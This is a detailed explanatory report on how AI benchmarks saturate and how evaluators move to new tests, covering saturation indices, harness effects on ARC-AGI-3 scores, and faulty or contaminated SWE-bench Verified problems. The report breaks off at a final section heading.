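# Benchmark saturation and the shift to new AI tests: effects on measuring progress over time

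## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MATH-500, for example, consists of 500 mathematics problems, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so close together that the scores no longer show which model is better. Evaluators then tend to switch to a harder test, or to a test of a different ability, and stop reporting results on the old one. Measuring how fast AI has improved over several years therefore requires combining results from tests that each cover a different period.

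### Scores, harnesses and composite indices

Benchmark tasks take many forms. MMLU, long a standard test of general knowledge for language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing yields about 25%. SWE-bench gives the model real problem reports from software projects and runs tests on the code after the model's changes. Evaluators often have a second language model grade essays and other open answers against written criteria.

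A model always takes such a test through software that writes the prompt, passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser, and sets how many attempts the model gets and when it must stop. This software is called the harness (often also the "scaffold"). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that every score is a joint product of model and harness. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for its models. This 9.5-point difference for one model is larger than the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in the standardized harness.

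The harness matters much more on some tests than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain (anywhere from near zero to 0.58), but even at 0.58, rankings could change considerably from one harness to another.

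No single test covers everything a model can do, so some organisations publish a composite index, a weighted average of several benchmark scores. A model that scores 90, 60 and 30 on three equally weighted tests gets 60, as does a model that scores 60 on each.

### One test, two uses

Buyers and developers use benchmark scores to learn which current model is best, while researchers and governments track them over several years to learn how fast the field is moving. Benchmarks serve both purposes partly because they are inexpensive to reuse. Once the questions and scoring code exist, each new model's result extends both the ranking and the historical record. In the 2021 paper that introduced the MATH problems, the best model, GPT-2, solved 6.9% of them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) reports leaderboard data in which the top five models solve between 98.2% and 99.2%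 of MATH-500.

As models improve, using a benchmark to rank them starts to conflict with using it to track progress over time. A ranking needs questions that today's best models sometimes get wrong, so someone has to keep replacing the easy ones. A trend series, meaning measurements made the same way at successive dates, needs the questions, the scoring and preferably the harness to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues add a third use, choosing which agent to deploy. They argue that a raw score properly supports only this third use, because whoever deploys an agent gets the model and the harness together.

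Some newer models already lack published scores on MMLU and MATH-500. Several frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) score above 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no score on either test for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The Indian models in the comparison have their strongest results on these two tests, so scores are missing where the comparison would be most informative. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, though. The same paper points out that a developer may leave a test out to save money or because the result is unflattering.

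### Three meanings of "saturated"

Some researchers call a benchmark saturated when models reach human level. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes saturation as the point where the best models match human performance within the margin of error. Laypeople can understand this definition, but someone has to decide which humans to test, and Akhtar and colleagues object that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. They also point out that a test can still distinguish between models that have passed human level. If people average 80% on a test and the two best models score 85% and 95%, both models are past human level but still 10 points apart.

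Another meaning is that scores have reached the ceiling, the highest score the test allows in practice. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) use the word this way in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, where a benchmark is saturated when its own ceiling prevents further improvement. The ceiling is often below 100%. If 12 of 400 questions have a wrong answer in the key, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%. Finding the ceiling would require experts to check every question, and Ott and colleagues note that such checks don't exist for the vast majority of benchmarks, so their ceilings are unknown.

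How far a model scores from 100% also depends on how many easy questions the test contains. Gupta and colleagues removed most of the questions that seven leading open models all answered correctly with high confidence, along with near-duplicates and questions they suspected had leaked into training data. This cut about 69% of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions. The top score among the same models fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, while their order barely changed.

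The remaining meaning of saturation is that a test no longer separates models. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, calls a test saturated when performance on it is "no longer a useful differentiator between highly-scoring models". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has members in nine countries and the European Union. Akhtar and colleagues build on the same idea with a statistical definition. They wanted one that works from public leaderboard data, gives the same answer to anyone who uses the same data, and applies across common kinds of score. Using human baselines or externally set ceilings would have made these goals harder to meet.

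Saturation is always defined relative to a group of models. In 2024 results from Gupta and colleagues, eleven open models scored between 51.7% and 84.1% on MMLU. A test that can't usefully rank frontier models may still rank small or older ones well, which is one argument for continuing to run it.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest reachable score. They use "stagnation" for scores that are indistinguishable but well below that maximum. The cause may be a limit that all current models share, noise in the scoring, or a test too coarse to detect real differences.

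A saturated test has no room left to measure improvement at the top, so the obvious next step for evaluators is a harder test, whereas a stagnant test may start working again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Models' scores clustered below the ceiling until new kinds of model arrived and the scores spread out again. An evaluator who had dropped the puzzles while scores were flat would have missed the jump, arguably the most interesting result in the series.

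Saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart from a flat curve. Ott and colleagues note that a curve can also flatten because researchers lose interest and stop submitting results. Akhtar and colleagues concede that good estimates of noise and of the ceiling are rarely available, so in practice the distinction is unclear.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce.

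The calculation starts from the uncertainty of a single score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 on statistical models for evaluation, separates two things a score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly these questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like these. Two models may differ clearly on the first and not on the second, because another draw of questions might have favoured the other model. For generalized accuracy, the usual standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, that comes to

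SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions.

Akhtar and colleagues make one change, replacing n with an "effective" number of questions, n_eff = n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5. At that value, a test of 400 questions counts as 20. They do this because the benchmarks they compare range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the raw counts, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated.

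Next comes the gap. With s₁ for the best score and s₅ for the fifth-best, its standard error is

SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ),

and the ratio R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap gives the size of the gap in standard errors. They chose the fifth model because most of their leaderboards listed only five to seven recent, highly capable ones. Going further down would have mixed in older systems.

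The index is S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The authors sort values of S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

Take a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. The gap is two percentage points, or eight questions. Everything now depends on α:

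| α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.4 points | 0.05 | 0.998 | very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9.0 points | 0.22 | 0.95 | very high |
| 1 | 400 | 2.0 points | 0.99 | 0.38 | moderate |

The same eight questions give a very highly saturated benchmark or a moderately saturated one, depending on a setting that the analyst picks.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this matters across their survey of 60 benchmarks. When they raised α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. Lowering α to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23.3% in the same bin. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92, with 48.3% in the same bin. As in the example, a larger α shrinks the standard error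 on every test, so S falls everywhere and the benchmarks move into lower bins in roughly the same order.

Five benchmarks for which the authors publish the full calculation show the same slide. The last column applies α = 1 to their figures.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Gap, 1st to 5th | S (α = 0.5) | S (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | mixed tasks, regularly refreshed | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
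| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77, high | below 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55, moderate | below 0.001, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22, low | below 0.001, very low |

The five benchmarks stay in the same order, but all their saturation labels change. Akhtar and colleagues write that most changes are between neighbouring bins. That may well hold for the full set, but three of these five move by two bins or more. MATH-500, where the top five models all score above 98%, goes from very high saturation to low.

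### Where the index falls short

The MATH-500 result points to a mismatch between the definition of saturation and the formula for S. A saturated benchmark is defined as having scores near its ceiling, but S doesn't test for that. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always treated as being at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 20%. LiveBench has the highest S of the five benchmarks with top scores around 79%, a case that Akhtar and colleagues themselves call stagnation. Contrary to the definition, the same gap between models gives a higher S near the middle of the range than near the ceiling, because mid-range scores have larger standard errors. On 400 questions, scores of 92% and 90% give an S of 0.95, while scores of 52% and 50% give 0.98. A high S therefore means that the top models' scores are close together, and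 the reader has to check separately whether they are near the ceiling.

The bin labels also conflict with the paper's own significance test. Akhtar and colleagues use the usual 95% standard, under which two models are statistically indistinguishable when R is 1.96 or less. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of about 0.02, so the first and fifth models cannot be told apart on any benchmark with a higher S, including nearly all of the "low saturation" bin. They credit Humanity's Last Exam with strong discriminative power, although its R is only 1.23. They also write that the spread on TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, although the gap is 6.7 points and its standard error is 8.6. If the standard errors were calculated from the raw number of questions, the gaps would be about 8.7 standard errors on Humanity's Last Exam and 4.2 on TruthfulQA, and both descriptions would be right.

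S seems useful for ranking many benchmarks but weak for judging any one of them. The purpose of shrinking n was to compare tests of very different sizes, which an evaluator deciding whether to keep a single test doesn't need to do. That evaluator would do better to use the actual number of questions and look at the scores themselves.

Even then, the standard error covers only the chance variation in which questions are on the test. It leaves out the effect of the harness, and changing that moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points. Leaderboards often mix results from different setups. The formula also doesn't suit every kind of score. Akhtar and colleagues warn that grades from a judge and ratings from head-to-head votes need their own estimates of uncertainty. This warning matters now that others are using the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*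 (2026) keeps the default settings and extends the index to seven writing benchmarks, and writing is usually scored by judges.

### When saturation is good news

Saturation is a defect in a benchmark used to rank models, but it can also show that the models have mastered a task. If the benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and every leading model scores near-perfectly, Akhtar and colleagues say that the task can count as solved.

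A high score alone doesn't show whether the test is flawed. Gupta and colleagues showed models only the answer options, without the questions. On about 4% of MMLU, all the models they tested still chose the right answer with high confidence. The researchers treat this as a sign of contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, though the wording of the options could also have given the answers away. Points earned that way are weak evidence of knowledge. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because it creates "false confidence that a capability question is resolved". A narrow test can also mislead, because models that tie on its questions may differ on the ones it leaves out. To find out whether a task is solved, evaluators need evidence from outside the test, such as results on newly written questions of the same kind.

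## How fast do benchmarks saturate, and does their design slow it?

By the broadest recent count, nearly half of the text benchmarks that AI developers commonly report are saturated, including more than two in five of those less than two years old. Scores on a few newer tests have risen from near zero to near 100% in months. Researchers have looked for design choices that make a benchmark last longer, such as keeping the questions private or having experts write them. So far, they have found thin evidence that expert authorship helps and none for the other choices.

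### A survey of 60 benchmarks

The count comes from Akhtar and colleagues. They wanted benchmarks that developers use, so they went through 61 model cards and technical reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. These documents reported results on 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the documents and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then searched the literature for tests that would fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, and ended up with 60 benchmarks, ranging in age from one month to nine and a half years.

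Twenty-three annotators recorded the top five scores for each of 60 benchmarks, along with its age, size, languages, answer format, known faults and how its makers collected the questions. On the saturation index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks fell into the high or very high bins, including 14 in the very high bin. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months.

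These shares probably overstate how many benchmarks are saturated. The index doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling, so the 29 include tests whose scores have merely stagnated, such as LiveBench.

The survey also provides little information about speed, because Akhtar and colleagues took one snapshot of each leaderboard and didn't record when a test had stopped separating the best models. The figure for the youngest group shows that many tests saturate within two years, but it can't be used to work out a typical lifetime. The selection rule may also have made old tests look more durable than they are. A test that developers dropped after a year would rarely have appeared in five reports, so the old benchmarks in the sample are mostly ones that developers still had a reason to run.

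### Six hypotheses about what makes a test last

Akhtar and colleagues started from six common beliefs about saturation and compared groups of benchmarks to check each.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests are more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
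| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert tests are less saturated at similar ages; synthetic tests show little saturation but are recent |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | all 60 | A weak rise with age; no significant link to use once age is taken into account |
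| Tests that generate questions from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. The survey could hardly have detected a benefit from privacy because it included only four private benchmarks. If each had the same 29-in-60 chance of being saturated as any other benchmark, all four would still be unsaturated about 7% of the time, so even the best possible result for privacy would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The conference abstract by Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless reports that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". The data support the weaker claim that keeping questions private doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay unsaturated for long.

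The comparison of templated and other tests is similarly inconclusive. If templates had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in the sample would still appear about one time in ten. Templates may have a real effect that the survey, with 14 templated tests, was too small to confirm.

In the raw comparison, expert-written benchmarks resist saturation best. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-curated tests that stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure. But expert, crowdsourced and synthetic tests differ significantly in age, and crowdsourced tests are older, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the questions from the effect of when they wrote them. Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design "may" help.

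The paper's main explanation is age, although the raw trend isn't statistically significant. The 60 benchmarks are split into three age groups averaging 20 each, and the saturated share differs by less than 12 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups, or about two or three benchmarks. The stronger evidence for age comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts each benchmark's index from its age, size, popularity and design features together. Age and size had the most consistent effects, and the model accounted for about 88% of the variation.

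That percentage deserves little weight, because a model with so many features can fit 60 data points closely and still predict new ones badly. The formula for the index also includes the number of questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.95 on a test of 400 questions and 0.61 on a test of 40,000. The formula therefore guarantees some link between test size and saturation, though the link isn't meaningless, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely.

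Akhtar and colleagues favour exposure as the explanation for the link between a benchmark's age and its saturation. Developers tune their models against the same test for years, and its questions find their way into training data. But a test from 2019 could also be easy for a 2026 model because models have improved, even if no developer had seen the questions. The authors acknowledge that their survey doesn't identify causes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by writing new questions at the old test's level of difficulty and giving both sets to current models. If the scores matched, exposure would not be the reason for saturation.

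### Saturation before large language models

Ott and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale in 2022, with 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public repository of research results, and covered 2008 to mid-2021. The repository held results from three or more dates for only about half of the benchmarks. Many tests of that period could not saturate because researchers hardly used them.

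For 654 benchmarks with longer score histories, Ott and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape (a benchmark with several scoring methods has several curves). It found that 460 kept rising, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump. Roughly a third of the curves therefore look like saturation or stagnation. This figure isn't comparable with the 29 in 60 from the later survey, which measured the gap between top models at one moment, not how scores changed over time. The 241 late jumps are a reason for caution about both figures, since some of the flat curves may yet rise.

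The repository was also far from complete. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets and found 14 that reported a record score the repository should have included. From these, they estimated that it held about a third of all record results. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A few missing records can make a steady climb look like a plateau or a jump.

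Ott and colleagues recommended benchmarks with several different sub-tests, partly to delay saturation. In their comparison of 20 popular and 20 unpopular datasets, the popular ones had more sub-tests. This is evidence about which benchmarks researchers adopt, but it doesn't show how long those benchmarks stay useful.

### From near zero to near 100%

Dated scores on individual tests give a better sense of how fast benchmarks saturate. The ARC-AGI series is a good example because its makers designed the puzzles to be manageable for people but hard for AI models. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model is given a few grids before and after a transformation, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

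The ARC Prize Foundation announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. That May, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. By December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* gives 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The five best entries are now within two points of each other. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries share the top score of 98.5%.

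Much smaller systems have also improved a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard while running on four graphics processors without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly competition, which uses private puzzles, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

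This evidence bears on whether privacy and expert authorship slow saturation. The competition puzzles were private, but models solved most of them anyway. Akhtar and colleagues had named ARC-AGI among the tests that held out for years, and its first version lasted from 2019 until about 2026. The second version, from the same organisation and with the same approach, was close to its ceiling about a year and a half after its release. Two tests can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the pace of model improvement at the time affects a benchmark's lifetime at least as much as how carefully it is written.

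Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen fast, though they are still far from saturation. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures the share on which evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% each. A 20-point lead is more than enough to separate the best models. Extrapolating from these scores to predict when the index will saturate would be risky, because the remaining projects may well be harder and human judgements of quality may keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

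### How the harness changed the ARC-AGI-3 record

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A model has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, so a model can finish every game and still score below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

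Frontier models began near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A test that every model fails is no better at ranking them than a saturated one.

Some of the early failure came from the harness. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, OpenAI investigated why and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older history (a technique called compaction), the score on the public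 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize has since published results for two setups. In its standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built, including retained reasoning and compaction. The standard scores for the later models below come from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's results of 4 December. The leaderboard doesn't list a harness for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which presumably comes from the adapter.

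| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

(Zvi Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79%, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, in November.)

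Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on which harness an evaluator uses. With the adapter, the test is saturated: the four models score within 2.5 points of each other, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads. In the standard harness, they are more than 31 points apart, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the same contrast within a single model. Depending on how much it reasoned before acting, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, but between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

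Mixing scores from different harnesses can mislead anyone drawing a trend line. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks, but in the standard harness alone the rise was 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for basing its launch on the higher score. The headline goes too far, though, because the newer model was much better under either setup. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning kept and its history summarised when it scored 38.3% on the public games, well short of what GPT-6 Astra later reached with similar help.

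ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score matters more. ARC Prize argues that a shared interface makes models comparable, and that a future general intelligence should manage with it. OpenAI replies that evaluators should test models the way people use them, and its products keep the reasoning and summarise the history. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it did, the standard harness wasn't neutral between developers. Either setup would work for tracking progress over time, as long as evaluators don't mix scores from the two.

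### Faulty questions and leaked answers on SWE-bench Verified

Scores can also flatten because the test is defective. Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older, and people have had more time to find faults in older tests. The survey therefore can't show whether defects cause plateaus. Defects in SWE-bench Verified have been investigated more closely.

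OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. Developers soon reported scores on it for almost every major model. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the models or the questions were at fault.

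OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

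The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and the share for the whole test is smaller. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If a model without inside knowledge fails all of them, it can score at most 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that. The faults alone could explain most of the plateau. The 16.4% share also exceeds the 5% to 10% error rate that *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had given for the test. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

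Some models had memorized information about the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the release notes of a later software version. To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different developers over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

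This method shows that contamination exists but doesn't measure how much it raised scores. GPT-5 was given the correct solutions before it asked its questions, although a second model checked that it hadn't revealed them, and the company doesn't report what share of problems leaked. A rough comparison suggests the effect could be large. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire six-month rise in the best score. This doesn't prove that the rise came from memorization, because earlier models may have memorized some of the same answers.

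Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so both can be present even when the curve is flat. A model that had become much better at programming might gain almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, while one that had only seen more of the answers might gain several points. Epoch AI's record also has a break in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its harness and scores improved significantly. Its default chart now leaves out everything from before the change.

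OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less contamination. It also wants more tests with privately written questions. Private questions should make high scores easier to trust, but results from the ARC Prize competition suggest they won't keep scores low for long. The winning score on its private puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in a single year.

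## Why do evaluators move to newly exciting capabilities?

Saturation explains why evaluators leave a test but not where they go next. After models saturate a test such as MMLU, evaluators can write harder questions of the same kind, as researchers did in 2024 with MMLU-Pro. Many have instead turned to testing abilities that models have only just acquired, such as breaking into computer systems or completing a freelance project. Developers, researchers, funders and customers all have reasons to prefer the newest abilities, only some of which concern measurement.

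### What one more run of a saturated test is worth

Evaluators learn almost nothing about the best models by running a saturated test again. MNIST, in which a model reads handwritten digits, is an extreme case. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as essentially solved. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or about 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so a perfect model would score only about 0.13 percentage points higher. A public leaderboard still tracks MNIST results, so people can keep using a test after it is solved.

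Cost is a weaker reason to stop running an old test, at least if it is multiple-choice. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, where a token is a word or part of one (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). If the model reads 200 tokens and writes 500 for each of MMLU's 14,000 or so questions, the whole test costs about $300. With ten times as much writing, it would cost about $2,800. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer test in which models change the code of real software projects, cost an average of $6.72 per task at the model's "High" effort setting and $44.70 at "Max". Running all of MMLU for $300 would thus cost about as much as 45 FrontierCode tasks at High. A company that can afford the new tests can also afford MMLU, so cost probably doesn't explain a missing MMLU score.

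Akhtar and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.05) between a benchmark's saturation and the number of developer reports it appeared in. This is weak evidence against the idea that developers drop tests mainly because of saturation, because they counted reports over almost four years. A benchmark that every developer reported until it saturated in 2024, and none reported afterwards, would still have a high count. The date of each benchmark's last appearance would be more informative.

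### How developers choose which scores to publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model with its rivals on tests the company picked. Franzen counts 15 lines of scores in Anthropic's November 2026 table, and one of the two new Claude models leads on 13. The best model available would lead on most tests anyway, so this doesn't prove selective reporting. Anthropic also included two results that its new models lost. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon won a test of business automation by 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's own cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead on one of the two scoring methods for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

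The differences in test setup are a better reason for caution. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Carbon 41.1%, but Fable ran at the "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at "Medium". On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, companies had used different tasks. Several lines had no score for Carbon.

Published scores can even suggest a ranking of models that hardly anyone believes. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in one week around the start of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that someone reading only the published scores might have ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first for agentic coding (programming that a model plans and carries out itself), ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie rejects that conclusion because the companies had disclosed very little about the harnesses, prompts and tools used to produce the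 scores.

A new test is commercially attractive because a low starting score leaves room for a large gain. According to Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, the first line of Anthropic's September table was Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test in which a model plans a scientific investigation, carries it out on a computer and checks its own work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, more than double the 24.7% of its predecessor, Fable 5. On a test where Fable 5 had scored 95%, the gain could have been at most five points.

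The same line is also good measurement, because the lead it shows is more than three and a half standard errors. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 29.0%, and each model's standard error is at most 4.5 points. A careful evaluator and a marketing department would often choose the same new test, so it is hard to infer a developer's motive from the test it chooses.

Some of the most prominent evidence in launch announcements comes from demonstrations rather than benchmark scores. Anthropic says in the opening of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are impressive demonstrations of new abilities, but the black hole problems are no longer open, so the next model can't repeat that result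 and get a comparable score.

### Credit for new datasets

Academic researchers have no model to sell, but they need publications. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites what the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, that researchers largely have to justify a new method by beating the best existing score. *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, reports a talk in which the linguist Emily Bender criticized this "SOTA chasing" (SOTA means "state of the art"). In her view, it rewards fast and often superficial progress over slow, careful work.

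The iron rule alone would keep researchers on old tests, where there is a record to beat. They move to new ones because they get credit for creating them. Since 2021, the NeurIPS conference has had a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Maintaining an existing test is less visible work, and Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards aren't regularly updated and may omit new models.

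Their list of 60 benchmarks also shows how revised tests become new benchmarks. MMLU and five benchmarks derived from it make up a tenth of the list. MMLU-Pro is harder, MMLU-Redux corrects errors in a sample of the questions, and Global-MMLU, MMMLU and MMLU-Indic extend the test to other languages. Separate names make sense because changing the questions under the old name would have made earlier scores incomparable, but they also mean that anyone who improves a test has a new dataset to publish. The evidence on academic incentives is indirect, since it shows where researchers put their effort but not how much credit they get for it.

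### What funders, customers and governments ask

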